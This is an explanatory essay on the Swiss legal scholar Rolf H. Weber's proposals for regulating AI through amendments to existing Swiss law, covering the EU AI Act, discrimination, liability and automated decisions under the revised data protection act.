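# Rolf H. Weber on how Switzerland should regulate artificial intelligence

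## Weber and the Swiss debate before 2022

Rolf H. Weber is a Swiss legal scholar who argues that Switzerland should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by amending existing laws. He does not want the country to copy the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, and he accepts general rules only in a few areas. Switzerland has no general AI statute. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to ratify the AI Convention and to change Swiss law where the treaty requires it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had adopted this convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024. Like Weber's 2022 proposal, the decision favours amending existing laws over passing a general AI act, but this does not show that he influenced it.

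Weber is a professor at the University of Zurich's Faculty of Law and practises with the law firm Bratschi. His *Publikationsliste* (list of publications) starts in the late 1970s with property law and moves on to broadcasting, telecommunications, energy and banking. His work on internet governance (who sets the rules for the internet), financial markets and data protection has most clearly influenced his writing about AI. He published *Shaping Internet Governance* in 2009, has written commentaries on the Swiss stock exchange and banking statutes, and in 2004 co-led a study of self-regulation for the Federal Office of Communications. AI appears late in the list, with a 2019 magazine essay on whether machines may decide about people and a 2020 article on automated decisions and fundamental rights.

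### How Switzerland makes law

Most federal statutes begin with the Federal Council. It drafts a bill and opens a consultation, in which the cantons (the 26 member states), political parties and interest groups comment. It then sends a revised bill to Parliament, where both chambers must pass the same text. After that, 50,000 voters or eight cantons can demand a referendum within 100 days.

Opponents of a law on a national electronic identity (e-ID) used this power to force a vote after Parliament passed it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group concerned with automated decision-making, noted that the opponents had no fundamental objection to an official e-ID but wanted to keep private companies from issuing it and managing the data. In March 2021 about 64 per cent of voters rejected the law. The Federal Council can also issue ordinances, which fill in the details of statutes and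 do not go to a vote. The cantons make their own laws in fields such as policing and schooling, and for their own administrations.

The Federal Council negotiates and signs treaties, but one this important does not bind Switzerland on signature alone. Parliament must first approve it, and voters can demand a referendum if it contains important legal rules or requires new federal statutes. Only after that can the Federal Council ratify the treaty by formally declaring to the other parties that Switzerland accepts the obligations. A treaty in force becomes part of Swiss law without a separate act of incorporation. Many treaty clauses are too general for a court to apply, though, so Parliament has to change domestic law to implement them, which it can do in the same package as the approval. The AI Convention raises this problem, which the Federal Office of Justice later examined in a legal analysis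 available on the website of the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM). The analysis found that Swiss law already applies to AI in full but would need changes if Switzerland ratified the convention.

### Ways of regulating

Lawyers in this debate argue about how broadly a rule should apply and about who should write and enforce it. The two choices are independent, and much of Weber's position depends on treating them separately.

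Horizontal regulation applies one set of rules to all sectors of the economy. The EU AI Act is the standard example. Vertical, or sectoral, regulation covers only one field. Mondaq's *Comparative Guide* cites Article 31 of the Swiss Financial Market Infrastructure Ordinance, which requires institutions that trade by algorithm to record all orders their systems give and to take precautions against disrupting the market. That rule predates the current debate about AI and works without a definition of AI.

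Hard law comes from the state, and courts can enforce it. Soft law consists of standards and codes that the state cannot enforce. The industry concerned often writes them, but international organisations do too. For example, the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 commit governments and companies to fairness, transparency and accountability, but nobody can sue to enforce them. Under co-regulation, which lies between the two, private parties write the rules and the state recognises or supervises them. Swiss banks, for instance, maintain their own code on identifying customers, and the financial supervisor FINMA has built that code into its rules against money laundering.

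### The federal position in 2019 and 2020

In December 2019 an interdepartmental working group of the federal administration reported on the challenges of AI. According to Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the group essentially concluded that existing law was broadly adequate and Switzerland needed no new regulation. Given that finding, the six law professors were not surprised that the legislature had stayed inactive. The only exception they saw was work on a legal framework for automated driving. They contrasted this restraint with the EU, which had by then spent several years preparing AI rules.

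On 25 November 2020 the Federal Council adopted seven guidelines for the federal administration's dealings with AI. Under them, federal offices should put people at the centre, make AI-based decisions transparent and explainable, keep responsibility clear, and help shape international rules. The guidelines are soft law for the government's own staff. They do not bind companies or give citizens a claim in court, and they did not change the 2019 finding.

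### The EU's draft AI Act

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission published a draft regulation that would become the AI Act. Müller (2022) wrote in *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU* that it would be the world's first binding regulation of AI across sectors. Because the Commission relied on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market, the draft followed the logic of product safety law. It placed duties on providers, who develop systems and put them on the market, and lighter duties on professional users. It gave no rights or duties to the people about whom a system makes decisions.

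The draft sorted AI systems into four levels according to their risk for health, safety and fundamental rights:

| Risk level | Examples | Consequence in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation; social scoring by public authorities; live remote face recognition by police in public places | Ban, with exceptions for police use |
| High | Safety components of regulated products; systems for hiring, education, credit, law enforcement, asylum | Detailed duties before and after sale |
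| Limited | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Duty to inform people |
| Minimal | Everything else | No duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

The high-risk level was the core of the text. A provider had to run a risk management system and meet requirements on data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the provider had to check that it met these requirements, usually without an outside inspector, then affix the CE mark used in European product law and enter the system in an EU database. Substantial changes later required a new assessment. Users had to follow the instructions, ensure human oversight and watch for risks. Fines could reach 6 per cent of a company's yearly turnover.

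The draft covered Swiss firms even though Switzerland is not an EU member. It applied whenever somebody used an AI system or its output in the EU, wherever the provider was based. A Zurich company that ranks job applicants for an employer in Munich would therefore have to comply even if its software ran only on Swiss servers. Müller expected the rule to catch a considerable share of Swiss AI providers. A milder Swiss law would relieve only the firms and public offices whose systems and outputs stay outside the EU. The Act adopted in 2024 kept the draft's risk-based structure and territorial reach, and added duties for general-purpose models and a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

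### Weber's first answers

In 2020 Weber and the lawyer Simon Henseler published *Regulierung von Algorithmen in der EU und in der Schweiz*, an article on selected questions about regulating algorithms in the EU and Switzerland. Weber's citations of it in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* (2021) show which parts of existing law he was already considering. Data protection law gives people a right to see the data held about them, and it requires those who process data to inform them and to carry out an impact assessment when the processing is especially risky. Rights of access to government records, and to a lesser extent to company data, promote transparency. Constitutions forbid direct and indirect discrimination, and personality rights in private law, which protect a person's dignity and self-determination, offer another basis for challenging it.

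He also cites the earlier article to question whether more transparency always helps the people it is meant for. They often do not understand the information they receive, or ignore it, and too much of it confuses them. Weber concluded that soft law should aim to make information easier to understand. This is a notable reservation from a lawyer who counts transparency among his leading principles, and it is an argument against any statute that relies mainly on disclosure.

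The 2021 article is more theoretical. Weber asks who is entitled to set rules, in whose interest, by which mechanisms and for what purpose. He proposes a cooperative model in which public and private actors divide the work, based on internet governance, where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups negotiate together. He reasons that if everyone concerned takes part, the rules are more likely to be timely, meet a real need and be followed. Soft law can also change with the technology and apply across borders.

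Weber also lists the drawbacks of private rules. They are not always transparent, some affected groups may have no part in making them, and firms that contributed nothing benefit from the efforts of those that did. They also have less democratic legitimacy, and breaching them may have no consequences. He proposes co-regulation, in which the state backs soft law where basic rules should not be left to private actors. He does not say in any detail which rules are basic. This omission matters because a critic of self-regulation could accept the principle and then assign almost everything to the state.

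Weber wrote that there is no legal vacuum, but that fundamental rights and the statutes that implement them do not protect comprehensively against discrimination. Bans on discrimination generally bind the state, so a person disadvantaged by a private company's algorithm may have no ban to invoke. Indirect discrimination is even harder to address, because a criterion can look neutral and yet burden one group more than another. Weber's assessment is less reassuring than the working group's in 2019, although both assume that current law applies to AI.

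Weber objected more to the form of the Commission's draft than to its aims. He argued that a directly applicable regulation takes power over private law away from the member states, and that a ban on a type of system stays in place even if later technology removes the risk. In his view, the Commission could have considered a model based on individual rights, as in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a model based on damages, or a cost-benefit test that puts the burden on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. He also found it surprising that the draft did not expressly state a principle of non-discrimination. He approved of its regulatory sandboxes, a tool he knew from financial regulation, which let firms test new technology in a controlled setting for a limited time. His main criticism was that the draft over-regulated, "as the length of the proposed AI Regulation clearly shows",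 and left too little room for self-regulation and co-regulation.

Length is weak evidence for that charge. A long text can be precise, and this one left minimal-risk systems alone. The complaint about co-regulation is also questionable. Weber names the codes of conduct as the soft-law element, and he is right that following one did not release a provider from its other duties. But the draft, as Müller describes it, also let standards organisations write the technical norms for high-risk systems, presumed that a provider who followed those norms complied with the law, and left most conformity checks to providers. That comes close to co-regulation as Weber defines it. He is more convincing on the balance between legislator and industry, since the legislator set the mandatory requirements and industry's role was to work out how to meet them.

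Weber wrote that the traditional method of concluding multilateral treaties does not suit a framework for AI. Yet in the same article he praised as excellent a Council of Europe feasibility study of December 2020 that included a binding convention among its options. Its drafters had reviewed at least 116 documents on ethical AI and concluded that such guidelines are useful but cannot replace mandatory rules, which Weber reports without objection. The two passages are consistent if he was rejecting detailed treaties that states negotiate among themselves and supporting a short convention of principles that leaves the rest to sectoral rules and standards, though he does not say so explicitly.

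The article contains no recommendation for Switzerland. Weber closes by calling the European debates a laboratory for other countries. In 2022 he proposed a Swiss framework law that would hold together targeted changes to existing laws, rather than a separate AI statute like the EU's. The law would be technology-neutral, meaning that its rules would not depend on a particular technique. Others in Zurich were moving in a similar direction. *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz* (Graf and Obrecht, 2021) reports on a conference at the university on 10 November 2021. Roger Dubach of the foreign ministry said there that Switzerland shared the principles on which international discussions had converged, but differed on method. International bodies were calling for horizontal rules and new instruments, while Switzerland preferred to reinterpret existing norms, correct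 individual statutes and add specific provisions, all in technology-neutral terms. Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications, with whom Weber had written a book on internet governance in 2009, said that negotiations on a binding Council of Europe instrument should start in mid-2022.

The conference also discussed the Digital Society Initiative's *Ein Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a position paper from a University of Zurich research network. It too preferred sectoral amendments to a horizontal AI law, but its proposals went well beyond small corrections. They included a duty to label algorithmic systems, a public register of who uses them and where, and a ban or moratorium on social scoring and on face recognition for mass surveillance. The paper also suggested a general equal treatment act to address discrimination by private companies, a gap that Weber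 had identified as well. This would be a new horizontal statute, though about discrimination and not AI. Graf and Obrecht record that a reversed burden of proof was under consideration, since victims can rarely show what an algorithm did.

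## 2022: a framework law instead of a Swiss AI act

In *Künstliche Intelligenz: Regulatorische Überlegungen zum „Wie“ und „Was“* (2022), an article in the Zeitschrift für Europarecht (EuZ), Weber considered what form AI regulation should take. He called the article a complement to the work of Braun Binder and colleagues, who had examined the legal problems topic by topic but left regulatory theory aside. Unlike the federal working group of 2019, he thought new rules were unavoidable. But he thought the EU's approach would probably not suit Switzerland, and he argued for a framework law instead.

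### Horizontal and sectoral rules

Weber grants that horizontal regulation has one advantage, avoiding fragmentation, but says such rules can hardly allow for the peculiarities of an industry. Health care does not necessarily need the same requirements as car manufacturing. He also thinks horizontal rules tend to become dense, and cites the EU draft, whose many detailed provisions fill more than 100 pages and will be hard to apply.

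Weber's best evidence is in a footnote about Swiss financial law. The supervisor FINMA, and later the Federal Council, set out to replace separate statutes for each kind of financial business with horizontal acts. They partly succeeded, but it became clear during drafting that some separate statutes, including those for banks, insurers and investment funds, had to stay. This supports combining horizontal and sectoral rules, and Weber claims no more than that. He writes that sectoral regulation has considerable advantages over a purely horizontal approach.

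Müller, who led the policy team at AlgorithmWatch, reached a similar view in the same issue. She doubts that one set of rules can suit both AI that controls factory conveyor belts and AI that helps to allocate social benefits. She also criticises sorting systems into risk classes in advance, because risk depends on purpose and context. She would start with a brief check for warning signs and impose more transparency duties the more signs there are. She also wants public registers of the AI systems that authorities use and a ban on biometric recognition in public spaces. Weber, like Müller, rejects a Swiss copy of the EU act, but he is more reluctant about bans because they remove a product from the market. He accepts them only where precautions cannot reduce a serious risk far enough, and names face recognition for mass surveillance and some social scoring as possible cases.

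Weber also points out that AI is a young technology and that statutes take a long time to pass. He expects new problems to appear within months and years, so he argues that the state should limit itself to a framework and let soft law supply part of the detail.

This is in tension with his preference for sectoral rules. Braun Binder and colleagues point out that rules for one sector, such as those for approving medical devices, usually have to be so specific that they can hardly remain technology-neutral. They would put most of those specifics into ordinances, which the government can change more easily than a statute. Weber does not consider that solution, though it would address his concern about speed without relying on private rules.

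### The DLT Act as a model

Distributed ledger technology (DLT) keeps a shared register on many computers, and blockchains are the best-known kind. In November 2019 the Federal Council told Parliament that it wanted the best possible conditions for DLT businesses, but it decided against a comprehensive blockchain law like Liechtenstein's. In September 2020 Parliament unanimously passed a narrower act that "selectively adapts ten existing federal laws" (Federal Council 2021). The Federal Council brought it fully into force on 1 August 2021.

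The draft of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Adaptation of Federal Law to Developments in Distributed Ledger Technology* shows the technique. It has no opening chapter of principles, only a single line stating that the act amends the statutes listed below. It then starts with the Code of Obligations, which contains Swiss contract and company law, and changes the article on shares so that companies can issue them as ledger-based securities.

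Weber would take the same approach to AI. The government would identify the relevant topics, examine where each needs new rules, and only then choose the type of regulation. The result could be a "Federal Act on the Adaptation of Federal Law to Developments in Artificial Intelligence", a title modelled on that of the DLT Act. He adds that amending existing acts would probably not be enough this time, because some topics, such as non-discrimination and IT security, might need new acts.

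Weber does not discuss the limits of the comparison with the DLT Act. That act mostly removed obstacles for an industry that welcomed it. Rules on AI would often burden companies to protect other people, so Parliament is much less likely to be unanimous. A federal amending act also cannot change cantonal law, and Braun Binder and colleagues name the cantonal police acts as one possible place for rules on face recognition.

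### What "framework law" means

Lawyers often use "framework law" for an act that states general principles and leaves the details to later rules. The DLT Act does not fit that description, but the law firm Bär & Karrer (2020) called it a "framework act comprising a bundle of revisions" to existing acts, so Weber was not alone in using the word this way.

Weber uses "framework law" in both senses. He describes an amending act, an umbrella that holds together various general and specific rules, made as far as possible by changing or supplementing existing law. But he also wants the state to confine itself to a framework law so that private and public actors can develop the rest together, which presupposes some general principles for them to develop.

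The difference has practical consequences. Once an amending act is in force, its rules are found in the statutes it has changed, and the umbrella itself holds nothing for a court or a standards body to apply. If soft law is to flesh out general principles, somebody has to write those principles into a statute, and Weber drafts none. Most of his text fits an amending act accompanied by one or two new general acts. His closing chapter distributes the work as follows:

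| Field | Form of regulation |
|---|---|
| Discrimination by private parties | Possibly a comprehensive general act |
| IT security | Possibly a comprehensive general act |
| Data protection, personality rights, unfair competition | General additions to existing statutes |
| Health | More detailed sectoral rules |
| Liability | A combination of general and sectoral rules |

The idea of principles comes more from the Council of Europe. In September 2019 it set up a committee, CAHAI, which wrote the feasibility study of December 2020. Graf and Obrecht report that Thomas Schneider, a member of the committee's bureau, summarised its proposal as a binding framework convention with basic principles, supplemented by binding and non-binding rules for individual sectors. The committee kept to this plan at its final meeting in late 2021.

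Weber welcomed the planned convention because it would leave member states considerable freedom, so Switzerland could take its own approach. But he goes too far in likening it to the DLT Act. The convention was to state principles and leave each country to implement them, whereas the DLT Act consists of precise amendments without principles. A country can combine the two only by first accepting the treaty's principles and then carrying them out through an amending act.

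### Discrimination: the example of a hiring tool

Suppose a private Swiss retailer buys software to rank job applicants. The software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people from postcodes where many residents come from immigrant families. An applicant from one of these postcodes is rejected and suspects that her origin counted against her.

If a public hospital had used the tool, she could rely on the ban on discrimination in the Federal Constitution. She has much less to rely on against a retailer. Braun Binder and colleagues list the rules that apply to private parties: statutes on gender equality and disability, a criminal provision on discrimination and incitement to hatred, and parts of the treaties with the EU. Each covers only certain cases, and none clearly covers hers.

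They suggest that courts could close the gap by treating discrimination as a violation of personality rights under Article 28 of the Civil Code. The law could then develop "organically", without necessarily involving Parliament. Only sufficiently serious violations would count, and the retailer could defend itself by showing an objective reason for the unequal treatment.

Weber doubts that this is enough. He calls non-discrimination probably the most central challenge in regulating AI, and he expects that a general act will prove necessary, binding public authorities and, to a greater extent than current law, private companies. He argues that adding a ban to many separate statutes would hardly be workable. That is a good argument against amending law after law, but not against the proposal to rely on Article 28, which requires no amendment. A better reply would be that case law develops only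 when victims sue, and a rejected applicant seldom knows how the software ranked her. Braun Binder and colleagues would also consider a general ban if Article 28 proved insufficient, so the remaining disagreement is about whether to wait for the courts.

The applicant would still have to prove her case. The Digital Society Initiative's *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the English version of the Zurich position paper, explains how a reversed burden of proof would work. She would only have to present credible initial evidence, and the company would then have to prove that it did not base its decision on a protected characteristic. Software may make this easier, because a program's criteria are generally easier to identify than a human recruiter's. In the postcode case, however, the retailer could truthfully show that the software never received data on origin, so the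 act would have to cover indirect discrimination expressly.

### Transparency and manipulation

The applicant can contest the ranking only if she knows about it. Data protection law gives her a right to information if the decision was fully automated, but that rule may not apply if a recruiter chooses from the ranked list. Weber takes up the labelling duty and the public register from the Zurich position paper. She could learn about the software from a label, but the register would not help her because it would list only systems that the administration uses.

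Weber wants explanations to suit the recipient and the importance of the decision. Companies would have to disclose an algorithm's basic assumptions, but not the algorithm itself. Where disclosure would reveal business secrets, he would weigh the interests in each case. He also accepts limits on disclosure for police forecasts of where and when crimes are likely, because publishing them could defeat their purpose. He considers transparency rules particularly necessary in health care.

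Weber is more content with existing law on manipulation. He concedes that the law has only begun to deal with it, but considers Swiss law flexible enough to cover the relevant problems. He points to criminal provisions protecting a person's honour, to personality rights, and to the Unfair Competition Act, which forbids misleading business practices. He found the EU's proposed ban on manipulative AI too vague and poorly targeted. He would only examine whether the Unfair Competition Act should define manipulation more precisely.

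Braun Binder and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but the details they give weaken it. The provisions on honour and personality apply to false statements only if these concern a particular person. The Unfair Competition Act covers misleading claims that affect the market, but often nobody enforces it, and there is hardly any Swiss case law on manipulation without false claims. Existing law is thus a plausible answer to deceptive advertising, but a much less certain one to a social media feed designed to keep teenagers watching. The Digital Society Initiative would examine whether such feeds require new rules.

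Digitale Gesellschaft's *Position der Digitalen Gesellschaft zur Regulierung von automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen* (2026) views Swiss law in general less favourably. The association considers current protection against the risks of automated decision systems insufficient and proposes a legal framework for such systems.

### IT security and liability

Data protection law requires companies to secure personal data, such as the retailer's application files. It does not apply to systems that process no such data, and the Digital Society Initiative notes that critical infrastructure, such as the power supply, may contain such systems. Weber therefore asks whether Switzerland should pass a general IT security act, as other countries have done. He expects this to take more effort than targeted amendments but thinks the interest of society as a whole probably justifies it. Private bodies could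 help write the standards, as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already does. The Digital Society Initiative would consider a form of co-regulation that makes such standards generally binding instead of having the state set specific requirements.

Weber leaves more open on liability than on any other field. Swiss product liability law was written for physical goods, and lawyers dispute whether software on its own counts as a product. Weber notes growing support for the view that it does, and Braun Binder and colleagues recommend saying so in the statute. It is also unclear what counts as a defect in a system that keeps learning after it is sold. Weber would ask who in the supply chain can best answer for a given risk. Usually that is the manufacturer, which can limit the danger through careful programming, but it has less control when customers train the system through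 use.

Weber names two possible reforms from the European debate without choosing between them. Parliament could introduce strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for making or using AI in particular sectors. Or it could create a general strict liability for AI, combined with compulsory insurance.

Others rejected general strict liability for AI. The Digital Society Initiative opposes it for operators and would examine only whether further sectors need strict liability. In a contribution to Weber's *Special Issue* (2024) of the journal Jusletter IT, Isabelle Wildhaber, who co-wrote a textbook on Swiss tort law, also advised against strict AI liability. She would prioritize revising the Product Safety Act and the Product Liability Act. She adds that sectoral law will already impose strict liability for many kinds of damage, such as damage from accidents with self-driving cars and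 drones. Her position fits Weber's own case against horizontal rules better than the general option he left open does, since that option would put a spam filter and a surgical robot under the same regime.

None of this would help the rejected applicant much, because she has lost a chance of income and product liability law deals with injury and damage to property. Braun Binder and colleagues report a debate about extending that law to some financial losses, such as those caused by lost data. Unless new liability rules went further, her compensation would depend on the law against discrimination.

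### Equivalence with EU law

The EU draft would bind some Swiss public offices as well as companies. Müller gives the example of a chatbot on a Swiss federal website that Swiss citizens living in the EU use. Weber expects the EU rules to protect people in Switzerland too when they buy from companies there. He wants Swiss standards to be compatible with the EU's so that products and services do not face new barriers in the EU market.

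Weber adds, however, that compatible rules can differ, since "equivalence does not mean identity." His example is data protection. The revised data protection act requires adequate protection in the receiving country before personal data may leave Switzerland, but that country need not have the same principles and mechanisms. He also warns against giving up too quickly the competitive advantage that less dense rules may bring, since Swiss companies can sell AI systems to many customers outside the EU.

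Braun Binder and colleagues had made a similar case, arguing that companies could decide whether and when to comply with EU law, and that Switzerland could become a place for experiments with AI. They also warned that too great a difference from EU law could endanger access to the EU market. The Digital Society Initiative gives a general ban on discrimination, in place of specific requirements on risk management and data quality, as an example of a more open rule.

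The comparison with data protection is the weak point in this argument. Under data protection law, an authority can assess a foreign country's law as a whole and then allow data to flow there, but under the EU's draft AI Act, each provider must show that its own system complies. A similar Swiss statute could spare companies some duplicate work, but it would not give them access to the EU market unless the EU agreed to recognise Swiss assessments.

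The kind of law Weber had in mind would widen the gap, because he suggested that Swiss rules could aim more at preventing harms such as discrimination and manipulation than at compliance with standards graded by risk. The maker of the hiring tool could satisfy a Swiss equal treatment act and still have to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk systems before selling to an employer in Munich.

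## 2023 to 2024: the government's review and the role of data protection law

In 2019 a federal working group found that Switzerland needed no new rules on AI. The Federal Council reopened the question on 22 November 2023, when it gave DETEC, the department for the environment, transport, energy and communications, until the end of 2024 to identify possible ways of regulating AI. DETEC had to involve every federal agency responsible for an area of law that AI affects. Its Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) led the project with the foreign ministry's Europe Division.

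The Federal Council (2023) asked for the analysis to build on existing Swiss law and find approaches compatible with both the EU AI Act and the AI Convention. The analysis was to pay particular attention to fundamental rights and cover technical standards and the financial and institutional consequences of each approach. The Council wanted to use it as the basis for commissioning a concrete proposal in 2025.

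This went further than the 2019 position because the Federal Council now expected a proposal, though it left open whether that should be a general AI act or a set of amendments. The demand for compatibility did not require either form, since rules can be equivalent without being identical, as Weber had argued in 2022.

### Weber's 2024 editorial

In July 2024, while the administration was still working on its analysis, Weber wrote the editorial for the Jusletter IT special issue on AI and law. He called the government's pace "rather leisurely" but thought this need not be a disadvantage, because Switzerland could learn from foreign experience. He saw no need for a comprehensive Swiss AI law "of over 100 pages" and thought it would be enough to make specific amendments and additions, mainly for individual sectors and sometimes across sectors.

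This summarizes the position in his 2022 article, except that he does not mention the framework law. The editorial has three paragraphs and mostly introduces other people's articles, so the omission does not show that he had dropped the idea.

Weber's argument for waiting is sound as far as it concerns drafting rules. But waiting also harms people whom current law protects poorly, such as the job applicant rejected because of her postcode, and Weber does not weigh that harm in the editorial. Its extent depends on how much existing law already achieves, and he is most confident about data protection law.

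### What the revised FADP requires

The revised Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP) came into force on 1 September 2023. On 9 November, less than two weeks before the Federal Council issued its mandate, the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner stated that the Act applies directly to AI. Thouvenin and Volz (2024) explain in *Datenschutz*, a white paper from a joint project of the universities of Zurich and Basel, that the Act is technology-neutral and covers all processing of personal data. They conclude that Switzerland needs no separate statute on how AI systems process such data.

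Three of its articles matter most for AI.

- **Article 21** deals with automated individual decisions, which software makes alone and which have legal effects on a person or affect her significantly. Whoever is responsible for the decision must inform her. On request, she can state her view and have a human being review the decision.
- **Article 25** gives people access to the data held about them. After an automated individual decision, it also entitles them to information about the logic behind it.
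- **Article 22** requires an impact assessment before any processing that may pose a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. The assessment describes the plan, the risks and the protective measures. New technology can contribute to a high risk, but the use of AI does not create one automatically.

Article 22 also contains an element of co-regulation. A private company can skip its own assessment if it follows a code of conduct that is already based on an assessment, provides for protective measures and has been submitted to the commissioner.

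In a chapter on AI in the courts for Fargnoli's conference volume *Automatisierung von juristischen Entscheidungen* (2024), Weber points out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits automated decisions in principle, whereas Swiss law generally imposes only duties to inform and correct.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman in Bern applies on a bank's website for a loan of 20,000 francs. Software calculates a credit score from her income, address and payment record, and refuses the loan without anyone at the bank looking at her application. This is an automated individual decision. Thouvenin and Volz also use consumer credit as an example.

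If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, the bank must tell her that the decision was automated. She can then explain that an unpaid bill in her record belongs to someone else with the same name, and demand that an employee review the refusal. She can also ask about the logic of the decision and have the false entry corrected. These rights don't entitle her to the loan, and the employee may also refuse it.

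The duties in Article 21 have two exceptions. The bank need not inform a customer if the decision directly concerns a contract and the bank grants her request, so it could approve a loan by software without telling her that the decision was automated. The duties also do not apply if she has expressly consented to an automated decision. A bank that obtains valid consent on its application form can avoid both the notice and the review.

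Suppose the software calculates the same score and recommends refusal, but a clerk glances through the file and confirms the recommendation. Thouvenin (2026), a Zurich professor of information law, explains in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz* that, on the prevailing reading of Article 21, a decision is no longer solely automated once a person takes any part in assessing the substance of the case. The woman then loses the special rights, although the outcome and probably the reasons are the same.

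| | Software refuses alone | Clerk signs off the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an automated decision (Art. 21) | Yes, unless she expressly consented | No |
| Right to state her view and to human review (Art. 21) | Yes, unless she expressly consented | No |
| Access to the logic (Art. 25) | Yes | No |
| Access to her data and correction of errors | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment by the bank (Art. 22) | If the risk is high | If the risk is high |

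It is less clear whether Article 21 applies if the clerk confirms hundreds of refusals without opening a file. One could argue that it still does, because the clerk takes no part in assessing them. Thouvenin, however, counts mere checking and approval among the cases that the Act does not cover today. Either way, the applicant cannot see what happened inside the bank, so she is unlikely to know whether she has grounds to complain.

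### Weber's claim about existing law

The special issue also contains Weber's article *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection). In the abstract, Weber accepts that AI creates additional challenges for data protection. But he says the existing rules, "properly interpreted and applied", can overcome most of the problems, without identifying those that would remain.

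Weber had been similarly confident in his 2022 article. He wrote that the provisions on automated decisions and impact assessments already dealt in detail with the need for regulation, and he expected that many situations would require applying existing rules rather than filling gaps. But he also considered some refinements appropriate, and at the end of the article he called limited additions to data protection law necessary, without specifying them.

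The two statements differ in emphasis but are compatible, because a law that solves most problems may still need a few amendments. Someone who read only the 2024 abstract would get the impression that Parliament has little to do.

The commissioner's statement supports Weber only in part. It means that AI is not exempt from data protection law, but a law can apply to a case and still give the person concerned little protection, as the second loan refusal shows. Thouvenin is closer to Weber's view. He sees basically no need for legislation on data protection in general and expects the commissioner and the courts to develop a sensible practice for AI. But his specific proposals show where interpreting existing law may not be enough.

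### Partly automated decisions

In 2024 Thouvenin and Volz expected that many uses of AI would count as automated individual decisions. Two years later Thouvenin writes that the special rules for such decisions have had hardly any practical importance. Few companies let software alone make decisions of this weight, and most use it to support their staff. He gives no figures, but if he is right, a clerk normally signs off on the decision, and software rarely refuses someone on its own.

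That matters because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendation even when one's own judgement suggests it is wrong. The tendency is stronger under stress or time pressure, and when people have to justify departing from the recommendation. A bank clerk with a long queue of applications may face all of these. Because she is involved, the customer loses the right to a review, even if she only follows the system's recommendation.

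Legal scholars have therefore long called for extending the rules to partly automated decisions, and a member of Parliament proposed this in June 2023. Thouvenin thinks this would go too far, because if any human contribution exempts a decision from the current rule, the new rule would logically cover every decision to which a machine contributed. The bank would then have to inform a customer even if a loan officer decided after a long interview and used a program only to check whether the customer could afford the instalments.

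Thouvenin would instead replace "solely" in Article 21 with "essentially" (*im Wesentlichen*). The rule would then cover the clerk who merely approves the software's decision, but not the loan officer. This fits the problem better, but the parties would then dispute how much the clerk contributed, and the bank holds nearly all the evidence on that. Knowing how often the bank's staff depart from the software's recommendations would help, but Thouvenin does not propose such a test.

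He is also unsure whether the existing duty achieves anything. Private companies generally need not give reasons for their decisions, and he found no substantive justification for the duty in the Federal Council's explanation of the bill or in the parliamentary debates. Most companies fulfil it with a general passage in their privacy policy, which few customers read. He would want research on whether people notice the information and find it useful before any broad extension of the duty.

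Weber had questioned the value of disclosure in 2020, and in his chapter in Fargnoli he applies those doubts to Article 21. He adds that machine learning results can be technically difficult to explain, and concludes that some human checking remains necessary even when automated decisions are highly transparent. This conclusion casts doubt on the existing law on automated decisions, which mainly requires that people be informed and leaves it to the person affected to ask for a review.

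The wording of Article 21 is the clearest limit to Weber's claim. Courts can decide what counts as human involvement, but they cannot easily read "solely" as "essentially", so Parliament would have to change the word. Such a small amendment to an existing statute would fit Weber's general method, so the example weakens his optimism about data protection law but not his approach to regulation.

### Training AI models

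Developers train AI models on very large amounts of data, much of it personal. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Herausforderungen bei der Entwicklung von KI-Modellen*, Thouvenin (2025) finds that this training regularly breaches basic principles of the FADP. People usually cannot tell that their data is being collected for training, and this purpose often differs from the original one. Training face recognition software on photos from social media breaches purpose limitation, but using X-rays of broken bones to train a system that detects fractures does not.

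A private company can justify such a breach by consent, by a statute or by an overriding interest. Consent is rarely practicable because too many people are involved. The Act does, however, list typical cases of overriding interest, including processing for purposes that do not relate to particular persons, such as research or statistics. The company has to meet three conditions:

1. It must anonymise the data as soon as the purpose allows or, if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, take other measures to prevent identification.
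2. It may pass sensitive data to others only in a form that identifies nobody or, failing that, must ensure that they too use the data only for purposes unrelated to particular persons.
3. It may publish results only in a form that identifies nobody.

Thouvenin thinks developers can usually rely on this provision, and his footnotes show that Weber shared much of his reasoning in a 2024 article. Thouvenin cites Weber for the views that the aim of training is to develop a model, not to find out about individuals, and that technical measures can generally satisfy the first condition.

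Thouvenin names Weber among those who believe that using an AI system "publishes" its training data. Thouvenin rejects this view as long as the developer has taken sufficient precautions, because outsiders could then recover personal data only through an effort nobody would realistically make.

If Weber is right, many developers could not meet the third condition. They would have to argue that their interests prevail in general, without relying on the listed example. Thouvenin expects them to succeed almost always, since training normally has no consequences for the people whose data developers use. But he also reports that models regularly memorise parts of their training data and that people can often extract some personal data from them. If a chatbot reveals somebody's private address, that has consequences for her, even though it happens when the model is used and not during training.

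In 2024 Thouvenin and Volz suggested that Parliament could add model training to the list of typical overriding interests, or that guidance from the commissioner might be enough. By 2026 Thouvenin was recommending the amendment, provided it covers only developers who have taken adequate measures against extraction. He considers the law fairly clear already and wants the change mainly for legal certainty. That supports Weber's claim, although the dispute over publication suggests the law is less clear than Thouvenin thinks.

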